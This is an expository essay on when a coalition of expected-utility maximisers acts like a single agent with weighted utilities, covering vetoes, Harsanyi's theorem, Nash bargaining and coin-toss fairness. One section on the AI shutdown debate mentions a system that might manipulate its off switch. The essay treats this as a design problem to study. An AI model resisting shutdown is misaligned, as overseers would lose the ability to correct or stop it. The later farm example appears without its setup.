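Each week the pizzeria delivers an anchovy or a mushroom pizza, with equal probability, and then offers one exchange. They can swap anchovy for mushroom, or mushroom for pepperoni. That gives them four simple plans:

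| Plan | What they eat | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | Half anchovy, half mushroom | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Accept only anchovy → mushroom | Always mushroom | 3 | 0 |
| Accept only mushroom → pepperoni | Half anchovy, half pepperoni | 0.5 | 2 |
| Accept both swaps | Half mushroom, half pepperoni | 2 | 1.5 |

When Alice and Bob can each veto a swap, they refuse both swaps, though each would be better off if they accepted both. So they sign a contract in which Bob gives up his veto over swapping anchovy for mushroom, and Alice gives up hers over swapping mushroom for pepperoni. They still eat mushroom in half of the weeks, but in the other half they now eat pepperoni instead of anchovy.

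The other vetoes stay, so the coalition still refuses to go from pepperoni to mushroom or from mushroom to anchovy. It now ranks pepperoni first, mushroom second and anchovy last. An agent that maximised the unweighted sum of the members' utilities would rank them the same way, since the sums are 4, 3 and 1.

This contract works because the two deliveries are equally likely. If the pizzeria instead delivered anchovy 80% of the time, accepting both swaps would mean eating mushroom in 80% of weeks. Bob wouldn't sign, because his expected utility would fall from 0.8 to 0.6. But they can agree to accept the swap from anchovy to mushroom only one time in four, chosen at random, and the swap from mushroom to pepperoni every time. They then eat anchovy in 60% of weeks, mushroom in 20% and pepperoni in 20%. Mushroom is as common as it was under the vetoes, and pepperoni has replaced some of the anchovy.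 Alice's expected utility rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and Bob's from 0.8 to 1.2.

The randomised contract also fits a composite utility function, though less closely. If Bob's utility counts three times as much as Alice's, anchovy and mushroom both score 3 and pepperoni scores 10. An agent with this utility function is indifferent between anchovy and mushroom, so it may well accept that swap one time in four, but it might equally accept it always or never. The one-in-four probability comes from what Alice and Bob were each willing to sign, not from the utility function. With any other weights, the agent would not randomise.

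### The general claim

Wentworth and Lorell claim more generally that members can gain from contracts like this wherever a committee's preferences are incomplete in the relevant way. The proof idea uses a pattern that Bales and colleagues use to characterise incomplete preferences, in which the group prefers x to z but has no preference between x and y or between y and z. In the pizza example, x is pepperoni, y is mushroom and z is anchovy.

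Suppose the group will sometimes have z and be offered y, and sometimes have y and be offered x. A committee refuses both offers. Under a contract, the group can instead accept each offer with some probability, chosen so that it moves into y exactly as often as it moves out. The overall probability of y stays the same, while some of the probability of z shifts to x. The group prefers x to z, which for a committee means that no member loses from the shift and at least one gains, so vetoing both offers was not Pareto-optimal.

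If no such pattern is left, the remaining unranked pairs behave like ties. Two options that are each unranked against a third are also unranked against each other, so the options fall into tiers. If the set of options is finite, numbering the tiers in order gives a utility function.

The two authors also pointed out limits of the argument. Their members judge each swap by its immediate result and don't plan for later ones. Members may also value something only for what it leads to. Alice might want mushrooms this week because she can sell them, and if the mushroom market collapses, a ranking she agreed to earlier no longer suits her. Finally, members may have different beliefs. In the pizza example, both owners accept that the deliveries are equally likely. If their estimates differed, they would disagree about how often each swap will come up, and so about whether the exchange of vetoes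 is balanced.

### Avoiding waste without complete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that a group or an agent can stop wasting opportunities without completing its preferences. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he argues that none of the theorems commonly believed to show that any agent will sometimes choose a dominated strategy unless it maximises expected utility actually proves this. (A strategy is *dominated* if another is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.) Most of these theorems do not mention dominated strategies. Of those that do, some restrict an agent's probabilities but not its preferences, and another assumes that preferences are complete.

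In one of his examples, the agent can't rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album, even when a dollar is added to the egg. Suppose it can either take the egg and a dollar now, or wait and then choose between the album and the egg without the dollar. It may wait, because it has no preference between the egg with a dollar and the album. It may then take the plain egg, because it has no preference between that and the album either, and so end up a dollar worse off than if it had taken the first offer.

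Thornley's remedy is a rule that the agent never chooses something worse than an option it has already turned down. The agent may still wait, but if it does, it has to take the album. The rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, as long as the agent looks ahead and its strict preferences are transitive (if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z). Suppose the agent liked the album less than the egg with a dollar, so the rule forbade the album and forced the agent to take something it liked even less. Then everything available after waiting would be worse than the egg with a dollar, and an agent that looked ahead would not have waited.

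Against Wentworth and Lorell, the objection is that their result depends on the veto rule. In the comments under *What's hard about the shutdown problem*, Wentworth summarised it as the claim that the pressure towards complete preferences comes from a short-sighted veto, which is not the only way to decide when preferences are incomplete.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proved theorems that support the objection. He proposed a rule called *Dynamic Strong Maximality*. At each point, the agent considers the plans still open to it that are acceptable by its present preferences. It rules out any that, at an earlier point, was strictly worse than another of these plans, and picks any of the rest. He proved that an agent following this rule and reasoning backwards from the end of its decision tree never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty.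 When asked where Wentworth and Lorell had gone wrong, he replied that their agent looks only one step ahead and leaves its default option only for something it strictly prefers.

Wentworth objected in the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that once such an agent has picked a plan, it behaves as though its preferences were complete, so the completion has only moved to the first moment. Thornley accepts part of this. He writes in the shutdown discussion that agents with incomplete preferences have to be *resolute*, meaning that they pick a plan and stick to it, to be safe from every scheme for extracting money from them. He also writes that resolute agents act as if they had completed their preferences when they face such a scheme.

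The dispute is partly about how many situations a ranking must fit. A complete ranking will fit the agent's choices in any one situation, but Petersen answers that no single ranking fits them in every situation. Suppose the agent chooses among the egg, the egg with a dollar, and the album. It will take either the egg with a dollar or the album, which an observer can describe as a tie. Now replace the plain egg with the album plus a dollar. If the egg with a dollar and the album were really tied, the agent would have to take the album plus a dollar. But it may still take the egg with a dollar, because it could never rank eggs against albums. A utility function that describes the agent's first choice therefore gives a wrong prediction for the second.

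Wentworth and Thornley were debating a practical question about AI shutdown. Thornley has proposed training AI systems to have no preference between earlier and later shutdown, so that they won't use resources to influence the timing. A system that filled this gap in its preferences might start to manipulate its off switch. Thornley's main reply is that filling a gap can't reverse an existing preference, and his design is meant to give the system a strict preference against resisting shutdown, because resistance uses resources that it could put toward its other goals.

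### Whether the objection reaches a coalition

The system in that debate is a single agent with gaps in its preferences. Alice and Bob, by contrast, each rank every pizza, and the gaps appear only when they act as a committee. Petersen himself remarks in the same comment thread that building a group agent out of several smaller ones differs from building one agent whose preferences are incomplete.

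If the deliveries are equally likely, Petersen's rule excludes "refuse both swaps" from the four pizza plans, because "accept both swaps" is better for both Alice and Bob. So a group that plans ahead by this rule avoids the waste that Wentworth and Lorell describe. To that extent the objection succeeds, since the members did not have to agree on a ranking first.

The rule permits the other three plans, and each maximises some weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities. "Always mushroom" is best if Bob's weight is less than two thirds of Alice's, accepting both swaps is best if it is between two thirds of hers and three times hers, and accepting only the swap to pepperoni is best if it is more than three times hers. Whichever of these plans the group adopts, it behaves in this situation like a single agent with a composite utility function.

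An agent with incomplete preferences has no reason to choose one of these three plans over another. Alice and Bob, however, each compare a plan with what they already get under the vetoes. Bob would not sign up to mushroom every week, because it gives him 0 and the vetoes give him 0.5. Alice would not sign the plan that accepts only the swap to pepperoni, because it gives her 0.5 and the vetoes give her 1.5. Accepting both swaps is the only simple plan that can get both signatures.

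The members also have a reason to keep the same weights from one situation to the next. Suppose they eat mushroom every week for a year, then accept only the swap to pepperoni for the following year. Each plan is permissible on its own. Averaged over the two years, Alice gets 1.75 a week and Bob gets 1. If they accepted both swaps throughout, Alice would get 2 and Bob would get 1.5. So if they foresee both years when they sign, a contract that covers both will rule out alternating between the two plans.

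An agent that followed Petersen's rule and foresaw both years would rule out the alternation too, but one that didn't foresee the second year could alternate, and no fixed weights would describe it. Petersen proved that when new options turn up that the agent had never considered, its earlier choices may dictate how it chooses between some options it can't rank, but however many choices it faces, it can still pick freely between others. A coalition with a complete contract can't be surprised like this, because the contract by definition covers every situation that can arise. The contract also makes the coalition resolute, because Alice and Bob are unable to depart from their plan, whereas Thornley's agent has to stick to its plan by its own resolve.

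## Members with shared beliefs: the weighted sum of utilities

Each of the three pizza plans that Petersen's rule permits maximises some weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities. A simple geometric argument shows that this holds more generally. If the members of a coalition share a prior and can draw lots together, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises the expected value of some weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that never change.

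### Reading the weights off a graph

Each policy is a point on a graph, with Alice's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical axis. With the shared 60% prior, "barley always" is at (6, 2), "sunflowers always" is at (1, 5), following the forecast is at (6.4, 4.4), and doing the opposite of the forecast is at (0.6, 2.6).

Suppose Alice and Bob toss a coin before the first season. If it lands heads, they follow the forecast from then on, and if it lands tails, they always sow sunflowers. This is worth 3.7 to Alice and 4.7 to Bob, halfway along the straight line between the two policies. They can reach any other point on that line by biasing the coin. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, call the ability to randomize this way the policy mixing assumption. It makes the achievable points a *convex set*, meaning that the set contains the whole straight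 line between any two of its points. For the field, the set is a filled-in, four-sided figure with one policy at each corner.

The members must all act on the result of the same lottery. If Alice and Bob each tossed a private coin to choose between two plans, Alice would sometimes carry out her half of one plan while Bob carried out his half of the other.

Take any Pareto-optimal point P. The points that are better than P for both owners fill the region above and to the right of it, and none of them is achievable. That region is convex too. Whenever two convex regions do not overlap, one can draw a straight line that separates them, and this one has to pass through P. It cannot slope upwards to the right, because it would then cut into the region of better points. So its equation is

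aₐx + a_by = c,

where x and y are Alice's and Bob's expected utilities and neither aₐ nor a_b is negative. Every achievable point lies on the line or below it, so no achievable point has a higher value of aₐx + a_by than P has. The two coefficients are the Pareto weights. With three members the line becomes a plane, and the argument works in the same way for any number.

In the field example, the upper edge of the figure runs from "sunflowers always" to following the forecast. Along it, Alice gains 5.4 and Bob loses 0.6, so the weighted sum stays constant when Bob's weight is nine times Alice's. With weights of 1 for Alice and 9 for Bob, both ends of the edge and the coin toss score 46. The two remaining policies each score 24.

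Nothing in the argument so far depends on a shared prior. It would work just as well if Alice calculated x with her probabilities and Bob calculated y with his. But the claim is about a single agent, and a single agent has one set of probabilities. If the members share a prior, the weighted sum can move inside the average:

aₐE[Uₐ] + a_bE[U_b] = E[aₐUₐ + a_bU_b].

The right-hand side is the expected utility of one agent that has the members' common prior and a composite utility function.

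This also explains why the weights stay fixed. A plan that is best for an expected utility maximiser at the outset remains best after any observation it thought possible. If a wet forecast arrives, the contract therefore prescribes the crop with the highest expected composite utility, using the weights set at signing. Critch and Russell derive this as a corollary of a more general theorem, in which the weights shift over time when the members' priors differ.

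### What Harsanyi proved

Critch and Russell credit their corollary to the economist John Harsanyi. His theorem of 1955 has a similar conclusion but starts from different premises:

- Each member ranks lotteries over outcomes by expected utility.
- The group also ranks these lotteries by expected utility, with a utility function of its own.
- If every member likes one lottery at least as much as another, so does the group.

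The group's utility function is then a weighted sum of the members' functions, plus a constant, with no negative weights. Harsanyi used a weaker form of the last premise, which requires only that the group be indifferent whenever all the members are. Under that premise, the group's function is still a weighted sum, but some weights may be negative.

When all the members are indifferent between two lotteries, the group is too, so its expected utility depends only on theirs. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each member's expected utility is the average of what the two lotteries would give, and so is the group's. The function that takes the members' expected utilities to the group's therefore preserves averages, so it must be a weighted sum plus a constant.

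The second premise assumes that the group is an expected utility maximiser, which is half of what the claim about Alice and Bob is supposed to establish. People who think a group should care about fair procedures reject this premise. Others object to the theorem's implications. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024) argue in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* that welfare analysis based on the theorem may overlook who gets what.

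The argument from the graph assumes only that the members have settled on one Pareto-optimal policy. Its conclusion is also weaker. Harsanyi's group uses the same weights for every possible lottery, whereas the weights found from the graph depend on which policies were available to the members. If a new crop came on the market and Alice and Bob renegotiated, they could settle on a policy that fits different weights.

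The AI Alignment Forum post *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)* (Diffractor, 2022) also distinguishes the two results. It focuses on the proof of the geometric result because that proof lets an outsider infer each member's weight from the outcome, even if the members never thought about weights or added up utilities.

### When the Pareto condition almost holds

Real contracts contain careless clauses, so a coalition may occasionally rank two options against the unanimous view of its members. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, worked out how far this can move the group's utility function from Harsanyi's weighted sum. He relaxed the Pareto condition so that, when every member likes x at least as much as y, the group's utility for x may be lower than its utility for y, but by no more than ε (epsilon). He proved that this condition holds exactly when the group's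 utility function is within ε/2 of some weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant, at every option.

Suppose Alice cares only whether the field is under barley and Bob only whether it is under sunflowers. Neither minds whether Bob sows the sunflowers in rows or scatters the seed. Their contract nevertheless ranks the options with these utilities:

| | Alice | Bob | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
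| Barley | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sunflowers in rows | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Scattered sunflowers | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The coalition prefers scattering by 0.1, although both members are indifferent. Any weighted sum must give the two kinds of sunflowers the same value. The closest sum gives each kind 0.95, which is off by 0.05, half the size of the coalition's preference. An agent that maximised this sum would make the same choice as the coalition between any two options whose sums differ by more than 0.1.

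If the coalition instead valued rows at 0, like barley, the closest weighted sum would be off by 0.5, which is no better than giving every option the value 0.5. Nascimento uses an example with this structure to show that the approximation can be worthless when the violations are as large as the whole range of the group's utility.

The theorem allows for errors in only one premise. It still assumes that the group always ranks lotteries by expected utility, so it does not apply to a coalition that departs from expected utility.

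### Cutting a cake

Critch and Russell illustrate their theorems with a cake. Alice and Bob own a robot that will give the whole cake to one of them or cut it in half. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. In the original example, Alice and Bob disagree about what colour the cake will be, but suppose here that they agree on all the facts.

Let w be Alice's weight and 1 − w Bob's. The composite utilities are then

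cake to Alice: 30w

half each: 20w + 20(1 − w) = 20

cake to Bob: 30(1 − w).

Cutting the cake beats giving it to Alice if w is below 2/3, and it beats giving it to Bob if w is above 1/3. The robot therefore cuts the cake for any weight between 1/3 and 2/3.

On the graph, the three options lie at (30, 0), (20, 20) and (0, 30), and half each is a corner that sticks out between the other two. Many straight lines touch the set at that corner and nowhere else, and each corresponds to a different pair of weights. Someone who watches the robot cut the cake therefore learns only that Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3. A robot with w = 0.4 and a robot with w = 0.6 would cut this cake the same way, though they might cut a cake of a different size differently.

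On a flat stretch, by contrast, one weight fits many options. At w = 1/3, cutting the cake and giving it to Bob both score 20, and so does every lottery between them. The contract might have the robot toss a coin between the two, which is worth 10 to Alice and 25 to Bob and is Pareto-optimal. The only weight that fits this contract is 1/3, but an observer who knew the weight could not predict that the robot would toss a coin, because a robot with that weight might equally well cut the cake every time.

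The contract must therefore specify either a tie-break or the odds of a lottery, as the pizza contract did by accepting mushroom one time in four.

A weight of zero causes a different problem, because a policy can then maximise the weighted sum without being Pareto-optimal. Suppose the robot could also give Bob the cake and smash Alice's favourite plate, which Bob wouldn't mind. A robot that gave Alice no weight would be indifferent between doing this and just giving Bob the cake, so smashing the plate would maximise the sum even though it is not Pareto-optimal. Critch and Russell's lemma that a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if it maximises a sum with non-negative weights therefore needs a small correction. If all the weights are positive, any policy that maximises the sum is Pareto-optimal.

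Requiring every weight to be positive can exclude Pareto-optimal policies. If the achievable points fill a circular disc, the best point for Alice is Pareto-optimal, but the line that touches the disc there gives Bob a weight of zero. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) shows that a point is Pareto-optimal if and only if it survives some series of rounds of maximisation. The first round maximises a weighted sum in which some weights may be zero. Each later round maximises another weighted sum among the options that tied for first place in the round before, and the last round uses only positive weights. There need never be more rounds than members.

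Alice and Bob can usually ignore the complication. Che and colleagues also show that one round with positive weights is enough when the options form a figure with flat sides. The options form such a figure whenever the members draw lots among a finite number of policies.

### Where the weights come from

The graph gives the weights for a policy that the members have already chosen. Neither the graph nor their utility functions determine which policy they should choose.

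The size of a weight depends on the unit of utility, which is arbitrary. If Alice multiplied all her utilities by 100, dividing her weight by 100 would leave the coalition's behaviour the same. Diffractor suggests thinking of the weights as exchange rates. Near any point on the edge of the graph, the members can trade a little of one's utility for a little of the other's at the rate given by the weights. On the upper edge of the field's graph, Alice loses nine units of utility for each unit Bob gains.

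What the members settle on depends partly on what happens if they don't agree. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that two bargainers should choose the point that maximises the product of their gains,

(x − dₐ)(y − d_b),

where dₐ and d_b are the expected utilities that they get without an agreement. He showed that no other rule has all of the following properties: the result is Pareto-optimal, it doesn't depend on the units of utility, it treats bargainers in identical positions identically, and it doesn't change when options that the bargainers would have passed over are withdrawn.

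Suppose the field lies fallow unless Alice and Bob agree, which is worth 0 to each of them. Following the forecast gives a product of 6.4 × 4.4 = 28.16, and no other policy or lottery gives more. This choice maximizes the weighted sum for any positive weights where Bob's is at most nine times Alice's. Now suppose their utility functions and beliefs are the same, but Bob holds the lease and would sow sunflowers every year if they failed to agree. That already gives him 5, the most he can get from the field, and any change would leave him worse off. They therefore stay with sunflowers, which maximizes the weighted sum only if Bob's weight is at least nine times Alice's.

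Because the fallback matters so much, each side has a reason to manipulate it. Diffractor describes Harsanyi's later model, from 1963, in which each side chooses what it will do if the talks fail, knowing that this will affect the bargain. The most effective threat is one that, if carried out, would hurt the other side far more than the side making it. A coalition's weights may therefore depend on which members could threaten which others.

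*Gains from trade*, a LessWrong post about a bargain between a slug and a galactic republic, describes another rule. Each side's utility is rescaled so that the gap between having no deal and getting everything it wants counts as 1, and the two are then added. The slug has a leaf and could gain a galaxy's worth of leaves, so the rule scales its utilities down enormously. It scales the republic's utilities up, because the republic could gain almost nothing, and the republic's preferences therefore dominate the sum. The post treats this as fairly reflecting the difference in power.

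With more than two members, the weights can also depend on who sides with whom. A commenter on *In the Pareto-optimised crowd, be sure to know your place* (Stuart_Armstrong, 2011) imagined three people who decide by majority vote how to divide a jackpot. Any two can split it, or all three can share it equally, in which case it grows by 5%. If the jackpot is 100, sharing gives each person 35, the best result for equal weights. But two people can get 50 each by leaving the third with nothing. That outcome is also Pareto-optimal, and it maximises a sum with weights of 49, 49 and 2.

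### Why one contract has to cover everything

Suppose Alice and Bob jointly inherit a cart and a barn, and can divide the use of each by days. A year's use of the cart is worth 1 to either of them. A year's use of the barn is worth 2 to Alice and 1 to Bob. Value is proportional to the number of days, and the values of the cart and the barn add up. Without an agreement, nobody uses either, and both get 0. If x and y are again Alice's and Bob's utilities, they can reach any point on x + y = 1 with the cart alone and any point on x + 2y = 2 with the barn alone.

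If they apply Nash's rule to each item separately, they share both equally. If they apply it to the two together, Alice gets the barn and Bob gets the cart:

| | Alice's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Half the cart each | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Half the barn each | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total from two separate contracts | 1.5 | 1 |
| Single contract: barn to Alice, cart to Bob | 2 | 1 |

The single contract is better for Alice and no worse for Bob. If Bob also got the barn for one day in eight, both would do better than under the separate contracts, with 1.75 for Alice and 1.125 for Bob.

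Each contract is Pareto-optimal on its own, so each maximizes the weighted sum of utilities for some choice of weights. Sharing the cart does so only if the weights are equal, because with unequal weights, giving the whole cart to one person would produce a higher sum. Sharing the barn does so only if Bob's weight is twice Alice's. No single pair of weights fits both contracts, so a coalition can fail the weighted-sum version of the claim even when each of its contracts is perfectly enforceable and Pareto-optimal on its own.

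The single contract is consistent with maximizing a weighted sum of utilities. With weights of 2 for Alice and 3 for Bob, the cart adds 2 to the sum if Alice gets it and 3 if Bob does, while the barn adds 4 if Alice gets it and 3 if Bob does. An agent maximizing this sum would give the cart to Bob and the barn to Alice, as the contract does. The same is true for any weights where Bob's is more than Alice's but less than twice hers.

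Alice and Bob could still handle the two items on different days if they fixed the weights beforehand and used them both times. Stuart_Armstrong recommends this to any two players facing a series of independent games, and he extends it to larger groups whose members deal with one another in pairs. Each pair has its own rate of exchange between the two players' utilities. He compares these rates to currency exchange rates, which are inconsistent if changing pounds to dollars to euros and back to pounds yields a profit. A group with inconsistent weights is similarly missing possible gains.

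Suppose players 1 and 2 value their utilities equally in their game, and so do players 2 and 3 in theirs, but in the game between 3 and 1, a unit for player 1 counts for as much as two units for player 3. Close to the bargains they have struck, they can then make three small changes:

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game between 3 and 1 | −4 | | +8 |
| Game between 2 and 3 | | +6 | −6 |
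| Game between 1 and 2 | +5 | −5 | |
| Total | +1 | +1 | +2 |

All three players gain, so the original bargains, taken together, were not Pareto-optimal. Stuart_Armstrong proved that such an improvement exists whenever the rates are inconsistent and the edge of each game's graph is a curve with no corners or flat stretches. At a corner, inconsistent rates may leave no such improvement, but then some consistent set of rates leads to the same outcomes. So a coalition of many separate two-party contracts behaves like one agent only if a common set of weights fits all the contracts.

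The same problem arises when the members don't know which decision they will face. Suppose a court will toss a coin to decide whether Alice and Bob inherit the cart or the barn. If they wait for the toss and then apply Nash's rule, they will share whatever they get, which is worth 0.75 to Alice and 0.5 to Bob on average. If they apply the rule before the toss, they will agree that Alice takes the barn if they inherit the barn and Bob takes the cart if they inherit the cart, which is worth 1 to Alice and 0.5 to Bob on average.

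Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, studied rules that pick a point from every possible convex set. He called a rule linear if it gives the same expected result whether people apply it before or after such a toss. He proved that a linear rule whose results are always Pareto-optimal must maximise a weighted sum of utilities, with the same weights for every set. Nash's rule is not linear, as the cart and the barn show. *Linear and Utilitarian Choice Functions* (2022) completed the result for two people by showing that the tie-breaks that preserve linearity are egalitarian.

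Myerson's theorem partly fills the gap between the argument from the graph and Harsanyi's theorem. It yields the same weights for every set of options without assuming that the group has a utility function. It instead requires that the timing of the agreement make no difference. A coalition with one complete contract meets this requirement in the simplest way, because it makes only one agreement.

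Negotiation researchers have compared the procedures directly. Ponsati and Watson, in *Multiple-issue bargaining and axiomatic solutions*, distinguish four procedures, including one in which two people settle the issues in turn but carry out nothing until they have settled them all. In *On efficient procedures for multi-issue negotiation*, self-interested agents face deadlines and don't know each other's, and each side does best when they negotiate all the issues as a package. In the laboratory experiment that *Beyond Dividing the Pie* describes, people had to work out both what to trade and at what price. They often found the right set of issues to trade despite lacking information about some of them, but good agreements depended heavily on being able to strike deals on bundles. These bargainers knew less about each other than Alice and Bob do, so the case for a single contract does not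 require full information.

### The assumptions so far

The conclusion that a coalition acts like one agent with fixed weights uses all of the following:

- **Expected utility.** Each member judges policies by expected utility and has a utility function that stays the same. Members care about outcomes, and the procedure that leads to an outcome matters to them only if it is part of the outcome.
- **A shared prior.** This is what turns a weighted sum of expected utilities into the expected value of one composite utility function.
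- **Shared lotteries.** The members can choose a joint policy at random and all follow the one that comes up. Without this, the achievable points may not form a convex set, and a Pareto-optimal point in a dent may fit no weights at all.
- **The same options.** The single agent in the comparison can observe and do only what the members can jointly observe and do. An agent that could also pool information that the members keep apart might have better policies open to it.
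- **One complete contract.** It covers every issue and every situation, or at least fixes one set of weights for all of them.
- **A Pareto-optimal choice.** The members know enough about one another's utilities to find a Pareto-optimal policy, and their bargaining doesn't break down before they sign it.
- **Perfect enforcement.** Bob still sows barley after a wet forecast, though sunflowers would now suit him better.
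- **A rule for ties.** Where the weights leave several policies equally good, the contract says which one to follow or with what odds to draw lots.

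## Fair shares and coin flips

A coalition may have to draw lots when its weights make several policies equally good. Maximizing a weighted sum of the members' utilities permits the draw but gives no reason to prefer it to simply picking one of those policies. Many people think a group should prefer the draw, and the economist Peter Diamond used that intuition in 1967 to argue against Harsanyi's theorem.

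In Diamond's example, a government has one indivisible good and two identical people to give it to. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, retell the story with a donated kidney and two patients who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. It is no better for one patient to get the kidney than for the other. Still, most people would rather toss a coin than simply pick one of them. If the patients are Alice and Bob, the two policies are:

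| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss for the kidney | Alice gets it | Bob gets it |
| Give it to Alice | Alice gets it | Alice gets it |

The two policies have the same result if the coin lands heads, and different but equally good results if it lands tails. Anyone who judges a policy only by its result in each column must therefore rate them as equal. Someone who prefers the toss cares that Bob had a chance, which neither column records.

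Some reasons for drawing lots are consistent with maximising expected utility. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, recall the trial of a seaman named Holmes, who helped to put passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge held that the crew should have drawn lots, partly to guard against partiality and oppression. An expected utility maximiser can accept that reason, because a biased crew may choose worse victims. Diamond's case is harder to explain this way, because nobody is biased and the coin still seems better.

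### The axiom that the coin breaks

Expected utility theory rests partly on the *independence axiom*. Take any lotteries A, B and C and any probability p greater than zero. The axiom states that A is at least as good as B if and only if

a chance p of A, and otherwise C

is at least as good as

a chance p of B, and otherwise C.

The idea is that C is the same on both sides, so it should not affect the comparison.

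Let A be "Bob gets the kidney", let B and C both be "Alice gets the kidney", and let p be one half. A and B are equally good, so the axiom implies that a half chance of A and otherwise C is as good as a half chance of B and otherwise C. The first is the coin toss, and the second gives Alice the kidney for certain. Anyone who strictly prefers the toss therefore violates the axiom.

If each result has utility 1, the toss has utility ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1. An expected utility maximiser can prefer a gamble to its average prize. For example, it may prefer an even chance of two dollars or nothing to one dollar for certain. But it can't prefer that gamble to two dollars for certain, because an average is never higher than the largest number in it.

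### A cake and two linear appetites

In 2025 the AI researcher Richard Ngo turned this into an objection to the idea that a coalition of expected utility maximisers becomes another one. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in exact proportion to the amount they get. If Alice gets a share x and has weight w, the composite utility is

wx + (1 − w)(1 − x).

If w is above one half, the weighted sum is highest when Alice gets everything, so Bob would not sign the contract. If w is below one half, the sum is highest when Bob gets everything, so Alice would not sign. At exactly one half, every division gives the same sum, and Ngo objects that the slightest incentive would then sway the merged agent. For example, if a baker added a cherry whenever the cake went to Alice, the agent would give her the whole cake every time.

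Alice and Bob could toss a coin for the cake, but Ngo points out that an expected utility maximiser can't prefer the toss to both of its outcomes. He adds that the loser would want to back out, though a perfectly enforceable contract would prevent them from doing so.

Ngo thinks the problem is that once the two have merged, no part of the new agent looks after their separate interests. He proposes a theory of *coalitional agency*, in which agents consist of subagents that cooperate and compete, and that are themselves made of smaller subagents. The members bargain over how to make decisions, and look for a procedure under which honesty is each member's best strategy. The classic example is dividing a cake by "I cut, you choose". Members might also vote, or take charge of different kinds of decision. For a larger composite, Ngo suggests a prediction market to supply beliefs, an auction to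 select plans and a vote to settle values. He conjectures that expected utility maximisers who bargained over procedures would often arrive at something similar, but he has no proof.

Ngo also compares these arrangements with a full joint policy. He grants that such a policy is Pareto-optimal but objects that it gives no guidance on problems the members did not foresee. A complete contract leaves no problem unforeseen, so for a coalition that has one, only the cake example still supports his case.

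### Multiplying instead of adding

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations, had already rejected the independence axiom in 2022. He considers a group that maximises a weighted geometric mean of its members' expected utilities. For two members this is

E[Uₐ]ᵛ × E[U_b]¹⁻ᵛ,

where v is a number between 0 and 1 that represents Alice's power. With v at one half, the formula ranks policies in the same order as Nash's product, provided that each utility is measured from what the member gets without an agreement.

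The group calculates each member's expected utility, then multiplies the results. Giving the whole cake to either person scores zero because the other gets nothing. Tossing a coin for it gives each person an expected utility of ½ and scores ½, as does cutting it in half. The group therefore strictly prefers the coin toss to giving either person the whole cake outright, but is indifferent between tossing and cutting. For other values of v, the score is highest when Alice's share x satisfies v/x = (1 − v)/(1 − x), so x = v. If her power v is two thirds, she gets two thirds of the cake or a two-thirds chance of all of it.

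Garrabrant's own example is a married couple who are choosing a city. Suppose their utilities are:

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Bob | 1 | 3 | 10 |

If they can choose only between Atlanta and Boston, the products are 3 and 6, so with equal power they pick Boston. Now suppose Bob has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which they would accept. If their fallback is Boston, Alice's expected utility is 2 and Bob's is 8.6, for a product of 17.2. If it is Atlanta, Alice's is 2.2 and Bob's is 8.2, for a product of 18.04. So they choose Atlanta as their fallback. The chance of California is the same in both plans, yet adding it reverses their ranking of the other two cities, which violates the independence axiom.

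When the offer falls through, a swindler might hope to sell Garrabrant's couple a switch to Boston for a penny. They refuse and keep to Atlanta, which they agreed on because Bob stood to gain so much if the offer came. A binding contract would hold an ordinary couple to the same plan.

Each of these plans also maximises a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities. Boston is the better of the two cities if Alice's weight is less than twice Bob's, and California with Atlanta as the fallback is best if her weight is between two and nine times his. No single pair of weights fits both plans, so an outsider could tell the couple from a single agent, but only by comparing what they sign in the two situations. If they had signed one contract before learning whether California was a possibility, a single pair of weights would have fitted the whole contract.

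### Why the group does not toss again

If a group prefers tossing a coin between Alice and Bob to simply giving Alice the kidney, it would seem to prefer another toss even after Alice wins, and nobody would ever get the kidney. Epstein and Segal reply that the group's preferences after the toss should reflect the chance that Bob has already had.

They show how with an example in which a group of two maximises the product of its members' expected utilities. The group has two units of money and one indivisible unit of health, which is worth 10 to whoever gets it. A person's first unit of money is worth 2 and the second adds 1. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, so that both expect 7 and the product is 49. If Alice wins the toss and the group then recalculates the product, keeping to the plan gives 12 × 2 = 24 and giving Bob all the money gives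 10 × 3 = 30, so the group would abandon its plan.

To stay consistent, the group has to count the branch that did not happen, in which Alice would have had 2 and Bob 12. Up to a constant factor, its original goal is then to maximise

(x + 2)(y + 12),

where x and y are the utilities Alice and Bob get now. Sharing the money evenly scores 14 × 14 = 196, while giving it all to Bob scores 12 × 15 = 180. The plan survives.

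An agent that maximized the sum of the two utilities would also share the money evenly, whoever won the toss, because an even split gives a total of 14 and any other whole-unit split gives 13. The contract therefore makes the group behave after the toss like an agent with fixed, equal weights, whereas a new calculation would have given the loser more weight.

### Holding the toss once

A commenter on Ngo's post argued that coin tosses are no obstacle to merging. Two AIs will want a Pareto-optimal result. If it lies on a flat stretch of the graph of achievable utilities, they can toss a suitably weighted coin once to choose one end of the stretch, then build a maximiser that aims for that end for ever.

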